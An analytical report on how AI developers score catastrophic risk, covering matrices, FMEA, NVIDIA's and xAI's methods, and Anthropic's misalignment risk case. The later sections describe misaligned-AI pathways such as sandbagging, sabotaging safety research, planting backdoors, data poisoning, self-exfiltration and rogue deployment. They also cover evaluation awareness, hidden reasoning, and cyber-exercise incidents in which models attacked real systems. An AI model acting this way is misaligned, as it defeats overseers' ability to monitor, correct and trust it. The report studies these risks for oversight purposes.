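# Numeric scores and safety-case probabilities for catastrophic AI risk: how reliable they are, how they can be manipulated, and how to audit them

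## What do these numbers claim, and who relies on them?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, assess whether their systems could contribute to a catastrophe and publish part of what they find. The result may be a word such as "low", a number on the company's own scale, a percentage, or a test score. Managers consult it when deciding whether to continue training a model, use it internally, or release it to customers. Regulators, investors and the public read the published results, usually without seeing the evidence behind them.

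Lawmakers and AI companies define catastrophe differently. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or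 cyberterrorism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) collects both companies' definitions. An incident that killed 80 people and destroyed little property could be catastrophic under California law but fall below both companies' thresholds.

Risk combines two quantities. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it came about, counted in deaths, dollars or some other unit. Likelihood is the probability that it comes about. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

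expected harm = probability × severity

When several harms are possible, the expected toll is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its deaths. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both give ten expected deaths, but the second estimate is far less reliable because no one has a long enough record to tell one in 100,000 from one in 1,000 for an event that has never happened. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths.

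### Four figures that look alike

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, grades a risk "low", it uses an ordinal scale, which ranks risks without measuring how far apart they are. "Low" is above "very low", but nobody can tell from the words whether it is twice as high or a hundred times as high. This is still true if a company replaces the words with the numbers 1 to 5.

A probability of harm is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to a stated event. Unlike a grade, people can use it in calculations and, over many cases, check it against what happened.

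Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. An assessor can put a risk at 1% after thousands of observations or after a single afternoon's discussion, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Doubt can also change the rating itself. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty". Confusing confidence with probability matters most in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because readers can easily mistake 95% confidence that a system is safe for a 5% chance of disaster.

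A test result measures what a model can do, or how often a safeguard fails, under test conditions. Developers use such results to set thresholds that trigger action. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a generational improvement in its models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Crossing it would show that research had sped up, but estimating the chance of catastrophe would require further assumptions about what the faster research produces, who uses it and which safeguards hold. Similarly, a rule that attackers must get past a filter in fewer than 1% of attempts would not mean that the risk of catastrophe is 1%.

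### The event behind a probability

A probability has a definite meaning only if its author specifies the event, the period, the systems covered and the safeguards assumed. Popular odds of AI disaster often lack most of these details. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", while Musk's figure is for "p(doom)", a slang term with no fixed definition, and none of the odds has a stated period. The estimates therefore differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are estimating different things. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

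Changing only the period a probability covers can change the figure about tenfold. If the annual risk were constant, a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, since 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105.

A public exchange in September 2026 shows how much the unstated parts of a risk estimate matter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). In a follow-up, he called the risk from current models "low" and said he worried instead about a superintelligence emerging as AI systems repeatedly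 improve themselves. Anthropic's official grade for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was also "low".

The two views are compatible because they concern different events. Anthropic graded its own existing models, in a report that covers the period to 15 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Hubinger's figure covers any AI that anyone builds until 2036, including systems far more capable than today's. It also counts only extinction, a much narrower event than catastrophic harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year. The first year's risk is low by most definitions, but the total over ten years is about 10%, with roughly half of it in the tenth year.

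The two claims are compatible, but that shows little, because "low" has no number attached and hardly any percentage could contradict it. The two events are also connected. Hubinger fears a route that runs through automated AI research, where Anthropic reported "early signs of potential acceleration" in August, and a grade for today's models is a poor guide to where that leads.

Journalists altered the claim as they passed it on. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept Hubinger's "more than", but Maxwell's headline has a flat 10%. The first sentence of Maxwell's article also adds "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from the post it reproduces, which turns an overall probability into one that assumes safeguards are missing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a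 Reuters story, gives a probability that AI "could kill humans", omitting "all" and so describing a far likelier event.

### What developers publish

Hubinger's percentage was personal, whereas companies mostly publish capability thresholds and verbal grades. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-rating organisation SaferAI examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are the policies that set out how a company will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risk. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using a seven-step scale from 0% to 100% for each criterion.

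| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

No developer expresses its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, as a probability combined with a severity. Three received partial credit of 10% on that criterion: Meta for expressing hope that risk quantification will improve, and OpenAI and Magic for putting rough numbers on severe harm. OpenAI defines the harm but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. On setting a risk tolerance by any means, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, with the rest below 10%. Developers score higher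 on criteria they can meet in words, and Meta earned 75% for describing the outcomes it must prevent in each area of risk. But eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds, often because they use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. No framework contains probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.

These scores measure companies against an ideal that the researchers call aspirational, and they concede that low scores may be natural in a young field. They scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

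The vagueness matters because the thresholds are supposed to determine when a company halts development or shuts a system down. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its "critical" capability level, and Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to pausing training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short. Meta promises to stop if its mitigations fail, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat. xAI writes that it "may" shut a system down. OpenAI and Anthropic also left themselves room to judge their safeguards against those of competitors, so they could accept a risk because a rival was already creating it.

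Findings about particular models appear in risk reports and in the system cards that accompany a release. Most of these grades are verbal too. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers. The grade was still "very low" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026).

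### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring a probability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They may express these estimates in numbers, words or both, so a company can meet this commitment without giving a numerical probability. The examples in Measure 3.4 include a grid of percentage ranges against damage in euros, as well as the single-word ratings "moderate" and "critical".

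The Code is stricter about accepting risk. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers in advance for each specified systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this step as comparing risk estimates with predefined criteria. Measure 4.1 is worded somewhat more loosely. Developers must take their risk analysis into account, but they define the tiers by model capabilities and need not include a risk estimate in them. They must add a safety margin to account for capabilities that testing missed, safeguards that fail and the past accuracy of similar assessments. They may proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise they restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the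 assessment. Their report to the EU's AI Office must justify the decision and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

SB 53 has no such test of acceptability, and it does not require developers to give a number or name a level of risk at which they would stop. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they review their assessments before they deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of third-party involvement, though the law requires no outside audit. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use, by default every three months.

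The statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This may encourage developers to use vague wording, since a prosecutor can test "one in 10,000" more easily than "low".

### Reliability, validity and manipulability

A figure is reliable if repeating the assessment on the same evidence would give the same answer. In Stelling and colleagues' study, one researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. The check makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't measure how much two independent scorers would have differed, and the researchers accept that reasonable people might disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The paper is also inconsistent about which company scored highest on risk analysis. Its tables put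 OpenAI first with 28%, but a passage in the text puts Meta first with 30%.

A figure is valid if it measures the risk. If a company graded every model "low", its grades would be perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of risk. SaferAI marks frameworks on whether they describe a process, so a developer can score well for having capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch anything. AI Lab Watch, a rival rating that covers more than written commitments, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scores them almost equally.

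Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes test results less valid. Repeating the test will not reveal the problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test will pass every time. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that evaluation awareness "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

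Manipulability is how easily an interested party can change a figure without anyone noticing. A method can be manipulable even if everyone involved is honest. A developer can raise its SaferAI score by redrafting its policy, whether or not it then follows that policy. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card. An earlier draft of that framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final version of the framework, released that August, no longer had them. Stelling and colleagues report no reason for the removal, so the timing doesn't prove bad faith, but a reader with only the final version would have no threshold to compare with the test results.

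## How do scoring scales turn judgements into one number?

A scoring scale reduces several judgements about a hazard to one figure. Assessors list the ways a system could cause harm. They grade each hazard on a few factors, usually severity and likelihood and sometimes how easily someone would notice the problem in time. They then add the grades, multiply them or take the worst one, and compare the result with a cut-off. A hazard that scores above the cut-off may need more safeguards, a senior manager's approval or a halt to the project.

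OpenAI announced a simple scale in 2023 that involved no arithmetic. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, the company would grade each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It would deploy only models graded "medium" or below and stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below "critical".

The risk matrix, a scoring method much older than AI safety, is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Somebody assigns each cell a colour or a word, such as red or "high", before placing any hazard in the grid. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) credits national and international standards, including US Military Standard 882C, with spreading the tool to fields such as terrorism, highway construction and climate change.

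Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, comes from engineering, and carmakers have used it since the late 1960s, according to SAE International, an engineering standards body. Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020), in *dP-FMEA*, describe the procedure. A team breaks a product or process into its elements and lists how each could fail, with what effect and from what cause. It grades every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means that existing checks would not catch it. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000:

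risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team fixes the failures with the highest numbers first, then grades again.

### Why multiplying grades goes wrong

The grades are ordinal, but multiplying them treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2. In the following example, two invented hazards are graded from 1 to 5, and the brackets show the deaths and probabilities that the grades are assumed to represent.

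| | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Product | Sum | Worst grade | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 5 (a million deaths) | 1 (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 100 |
| Hazard B | 2 (ten deaths) | 3 (1 in 100) | 2 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0.1 |

B has the higher product, so a team working down the list would deal with it first, even though A's expected toll is a thousand times as high. The ranking also depends on arbitrary labels. If the team called its top severity grade 7 instead of 5, the order of hazards by severity would stay the same, but A's product would rise to 14 and A would rank above B.

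Adding the grades puts A first, but its lead of 8 to 7 does not show the thousandfold gap. Addition would be right if each step on every scale multiplied the risk by the same amount, because the grades would then behave like logarithms, which add when the underlying quantities multiply. Real scales seldom have even steps. In the car industry guidance that Maisano and colleagues reproduce, moving from an occurrence grade of 3 to a 4 raises the failure probability tenfold, from about 0.001% to about 0.01%, but raises the risk priority number by only a third. Moving from 9 to 10 just doubles the probability, from about 5% to about 10%. Taking the worst grade as the score also puts A first and needs no arithmetic, but A would get the same score if its likelihood grade were 5 instead of 1.

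Very different failures can also share a score. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020) compares a failure graded 10 × 8 × 3 with one graded 3 × 8 × 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. Engineers knew of this problem and gave special attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed" and lists gaps in the scale among its faults. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are products of three grades, and none lies between 900 and 1,000, so a cut-off of 901 would be as strict as one of 1,000.

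### Cox's results on risk matrices

An assessor using a risk matrix looks up a cell instead of multiplying scores, but Cox showed that a matrix can still misrank hazards. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because it puts hazards of very different sizes in the same category. Two users can also give the same hazard opposite ratings because they have to interpret the bands themselves.

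Cox's most serious finding is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking hazards less accurately than a coin toss, when hazards become rarer as they become more severe. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that a 2×2 matrix splits each at 0.5, and that every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. The matrix marks a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is medium, with a risk (frequency times severity) of 0.065. One with 0.375 for both is low, with a risk of 0.14. In this case, the matrix gets every comparison between a medium and a low hazard backwards.

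Severe accidents are often rarer than mild ones because people work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's error, in which a matrix rates a smaller risk above a larger one, in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the matrix ordered the real infections sensibly. The low category held risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, while the Epstein-Barr virus, in the medium category, scored 90. The researchers produced a misranking only by generating extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but it rated a real infection as low even though the same curve put its risk at 10. The study confirms that the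 error can happen with realistic numbers, but it can't establish how often, because it covered only twelve infections and the researchers assigned the severity values by judgement.

Cox also worked out which matrices are consistent with the quantities behind them. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three conditions:

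- Every hazard in a red cell must carry more risk than every hazard in a green one.
- A hazard that grows steadily in both likelihood and severity must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
- Equal risks must get equal colours, at least at the red and green extremes.

On a 3×3 grid, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The row of lowest likelihood and the column of lowest severity are green, the cell where both are highest is red, and the other three cells are yellow. Even this grid cannot rank every pair of risks correctly, because lines of equal risk curve downwards across it instead of following the horizontal and vertical borders of its cells.

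Under the theorem, the whole bottom row must be green, so a hazard in the lowest likelihood band gets the mildest colour even if it could kill millions. An assessor who colours the cell for the least likely, most severe hazards red will also mark some negligible risks red, because the lowest band runs down to zero. Giving the band a floor, such as one in a million, avoids this problem, but then the assessor has to know whether a catastrophe that has never happened has a probability above one in a million.

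### NVIDIA's two scores

NVIDIA has the most explicit scoring method of any AI developer. It mainly makes chips but also releases AI models, and it says it is not currently developing frontier models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the method that applies from August 2025, which has two stages and uses all three ways of combining grades.

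In the first stage, each model gets a grade from MR1 to MR5 ("model risk") on each of three criteria, and its score is the highest of the three grades. NVIDIA describes the entries below as examples.

| Grade | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, none specified | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, translation | Answers requests only | Engineers document test results |
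| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
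| MR5 | (none) | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

The cut-offs in this stage determine who must approve a model. Because only the highest grade counts, a harmless intended use cannot offset a dangerous capability. Ordinary safeguards do not lower the grade either, although NVIDIA can move a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it for a narrow use and restricting it to that use by technical means. Every frontier model starts at MR5, so the score cannot distinguish a dangerous frontier model from a safer one.

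The second stage scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Grades |
|---|---|
| Frequency | very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
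| Predictability | localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Severity combines duration and speed of onset, so the number of people harmed does not enter the score. Suppose a model could help someone start a pandemic, and an assessor grades this hazard very low in frequency (1), permanent and gradual (2.5), and latent and random (4). Its score is 1 × 2.5 × 4 = 10. A shop's chatbot that often gives customers the wrong opening hours might be graded high in frequency (4), transient and instantaneous (2.5), and hard to detect and uniform (2). Its score would be 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20, twice that of the pandemic hazard.

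NVIDIA sets no score above which a hazard is unacceptable. Simkin and colleagues write that the exact quantity of a single risk "does not provide much insight" and that comparing risks across models is more valuable. The first point is a sensible reason not to read much into a score of 20, but scores made by multiplying ordinal grades are also poorly suited to comparing risks.

NVIDIA's template for recording an assessment also has an arithmetical problem. It gives disinformation an initial score of 49, which is impossible because the formula's scores jump from 48 to 64. Three safeguards then lower the score to 5: blocking toxic prompts to reduce frequency, limiting the rate of requests to slow the onset, and watermarking output to make it easier to detect. If 49 is a slip for 48, these safeguards can reach 5 only if the prompt filter cuts the frequency from the top grade to the bottom one.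 NVIDIA attaches no percentages to those grades, so nobody could check such a reduction against data. The template is only an illustration, but an assessment of a real model would rest on the same undefined grades.

### Counting 64 factors

Two independent researchers, Murphy and Matthews (2026), propose replacing some of the guesswork with facts that someone can document. They presented their paper, *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They designed the proposal for organisations outside the technology industry that use AI, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, so the hazards it covers are mostly data leaks, biased decisions and unreliable suppliers.

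The framework has 64 factors in seven categories: security and control, data, perception and understanding, ethics and human rights, models, business and law, and third parties. Some factors bear on likelihood and others on impact. Assessors no longer have to guess how likely a biased decision is. They look up whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected population is and how often such incidents have happened before. As a rule of thumb, each rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for every relevant factor. A leak of sensitive data that involves many users, very sensitive records and very valuable records gets an impact of at least 4. The final score also takes in how well the organisation's controls work, again on a scale of 1 to 5:

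score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

A reviewer can check whether anyone ran a bias test more easily than they can check a hunch. The points given to each factor are more arbitrary. Every factor adds the same amount unless the assessor decides otherwise, so having a million users counts for as much as a gap in the documentation. Murphy and Matthews accept that some factors may affect both likelihood and impact, but argue that small overlaps matter little because their scoring is additive. However, the last step multiplies the likelihood and impact ratings, so an overlap that raises both from 3 to 4 raises their product from 9 to 16.

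The term for controls has a worse flaw, because a control effectiveness of 5 makes the bracket, and therefore the score, zero whatever the likelihood and impact. A hazard rated the maximum 5 for both would then rank below a trivial one rated 1 for both with controls at 4, which scores 0.2. Engineers rarely have grounds to call a safeguard perfect, and the small chance that the safeguard fails may be most of the risk from a catastrophic hazard.

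Murphy and Matthews report no trial of the framework. They write that it still needs validation in real organisations, including tests of whether it reduces incidents.

### xAI's limits on test results

xAI's numbers worked differently. The framework that xAI (2025) published in December 2025 had two criteria for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

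These are measured rates, so doubling one has a clear meaning, unlike doubling a grade. Like other test results, they are not probabilities of harm. Repeated attempts also make the first limit less strict than it sounds. If a model answered 5% of restricted queries at random, a user who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a user who learned which phrasings work could do better. The second limit would have let through a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases.

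xAI had set the same limits in August 2025. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls them "near-meaningless". It also quotes the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, in which xAI reasoned that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. As the post points out, the criterion had no exception for coding models.

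In December xAI planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) has neither of the old limits and no numerical replacement. xAI now commits to estimating the probability and severity of each risk and to proceeding only if the risk is acceptable. The framework refers to "risk tiers" without defining them, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new approach could be better, since it is at least meant to assess risk. But outsiders with a model's test results can no longer check whether it meets xAI's criteria, as they could under the old limits.

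### The case for scoring anyway

The main argument for scales is that they take little effort. A group can grade dozens of hazards in an afternoon, while estimating a probability for each might take months and need data that nobody has. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds matrices very effective for producing timely results in a workshop and presenting them, though he warns that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. Listing the hazards may be more useful than scoring them, because a team that has to fill in a row for every way a system could fail will probably think of some it would otherwise have missed.

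Scales can also do rough triage. Cox's first condition guarantees that a properly coloured matrix separates its red hazards from its green ones, which is enough to decide what to examine first. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend keeping matrices on similar grounds, to inform decisions but not to drive them. The ratings can't be added up, however. According to the international standard they quote, no number of low risks can be said to equal a medium one, so a column of green cells does not mean that the total risk is low. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, also showed that funding projects from the top of a priority list may not reduce risk the most when the projects' benefits are correlated. For instance, two filters that stop the same attack might both rank near the top, though the second adds little once the first is in place.

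SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues for putting numbers on AI risk. It says the nuclear industry's first risk estimates were poor but led experts to publish their methods, invite criticism and improve them. This supports scoring scales only if each grade stands for a stated range of probability or harm. Otherwise, critics can't show that a 3 should have been a 4. Weather forecasters face a similar problem with colour-coded warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes deriving the colours from probabilistic forecasts so that forecasters can later check the warnings against what happened.

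In 2019 the American car industry body, AIAG, and its German counterpart published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). Teams still list possible failures and grade each for severity, occurrence and detection. Instead of multiplying the grades, they look up the combination in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

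## How did Anthropic break misalignment risk into factors?

In August 2026 Anthropic based its misalignment case on a product of probabilities and amounts of harm, which can be meaningfully multiplied, unlike grades. But it described the factors in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", so readers who want a number have to supply their own.

The 186-page Risk Report came out on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). In the report, Anthropic assesses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument is the most formal of the three and mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported, does not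 plan to release.

### What counts as risk

Anthropic applies the term "misaligned" to individual computations rather than whole models. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for example because it is unethical, illegal, or in conflict with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Scheming inside the network counts even if nobody observes it and the output looks harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary, that honest mistakes and sloppy code do not count.

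Risk is then the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" that such computations cause. "Unmitigated" means that only harm that gets past the safeguards counts. Anthropic looks for this harm along eight pathways:

- holding back effort across safety research in general, a form of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- planting backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use
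- poisoning the training data of future models
- escaping to outside computers and operating there independently ("self-exfiltration")
- running undetected inside Anthropic's own systems (a "rogue internal deployment")
- undermining research at other large AI developers
- undermining decisions within major governments

On most of these pathways, a model's actions would lead to catastrophe only later and indirectly, for example through a flawed safety study or a corrupted successor model. Someone who caught a model misbehaving would still have to guess how much harm it would eventually have caused.

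### The formula

Anthropic first divides the total into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + risk from other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and acts through one of the eight pathways. Misalignment is "engineered" if a person or another AI put it there on purpose. Anthropic then splits covered risk again:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown severe pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment

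Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. The pervasive kind appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. The context-dependent kind appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each of the three terms is a product:

risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not mitigated

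Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition. All misalignment is either known or unknown, and all unknown misalignment is either pervasive or context-dependent. The product formula also holds for any model, including one certain to cause a catastrophe, so it contains no information about Claude until someone fills in the factors.

By definition, the last factor is the share of harm, rather than of incidents, that safeguards would fail to prevent if the misalignment exists. If safeguards stop nine attempts out of ten but the tenth would do 90% of the damage, the unmitigated share is 90%. Safeguards may also perform much worse when the misalignment exists than they do on average.

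Anthropic's claims fill in the factors as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Harm if it occurs | Share not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with occurrence (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

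Claims 7 and 8 cover the other pathways and engineered misalignment. The missing entry is for the worst case, a model with dangerous tendencies across most of its work. Multiplying a very small probability by an unstated harm could give almost any result, so the grade for this term depends on an assumption about harm that readers cannot see.

### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The evidence is that the models did poorly in tests of the skills this would take: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. The table omits Claim 1 because it is not about any single factor.

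The other claims need this one because Anthropic's main evidence against hidden misalignment is that it has looked and found none. How much that is worth depends on how often a misaligned model would give itself away. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before anyone tests it, and that an aligned model never shows warning signs. If a misaligned model would show them 95% of the time, the chance of misalignment after a clean result is

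(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.55%

If the model can hide well enough to show signs only half the time, the same clean result leaves a chance of 5.3%, almost ten times as high. The ability to hide also weakens the safeguards, because monitoring can't stop behavior that it fails to detect.

Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests, where a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself warns that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect and may deliberately underperform in them. Mowshowitz still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he expects it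 to become less so.

Claim 1 treats a model's written reasoning as a guide to what it knows and intends, and a later finding makes the claim harder to rely on. Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found that one model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, while its actions were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that the models were only ever trying to solve the exercise, so they were not pursuing a hidden goal. But that model's written reasoning may still have been a poor guide to what it knew and intended.

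### Known misalignment and the safeguards against it

Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave, so for known misalignment the case depends on harm and mitigation. Claim 2 is that the expected harm is low. Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen came from models trying too hard to finish a task, and that none of it was covert. It makes an exception for sandbagging, which is hard to detect. It also discloses that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the report. Mowshowitz finds the claim reasonable for catastrophic harm, but he suspects that Anthropic overrates its evidence that the misbehaviour only served the assigned task.

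Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For harm that it could still reverse, Anthropic argues in four steps. A model trying to cause serious harm would have to make many attempts. Some of them would take place where Anthropic monitors its models. Anthropic would detect at least one of them and then act in time.

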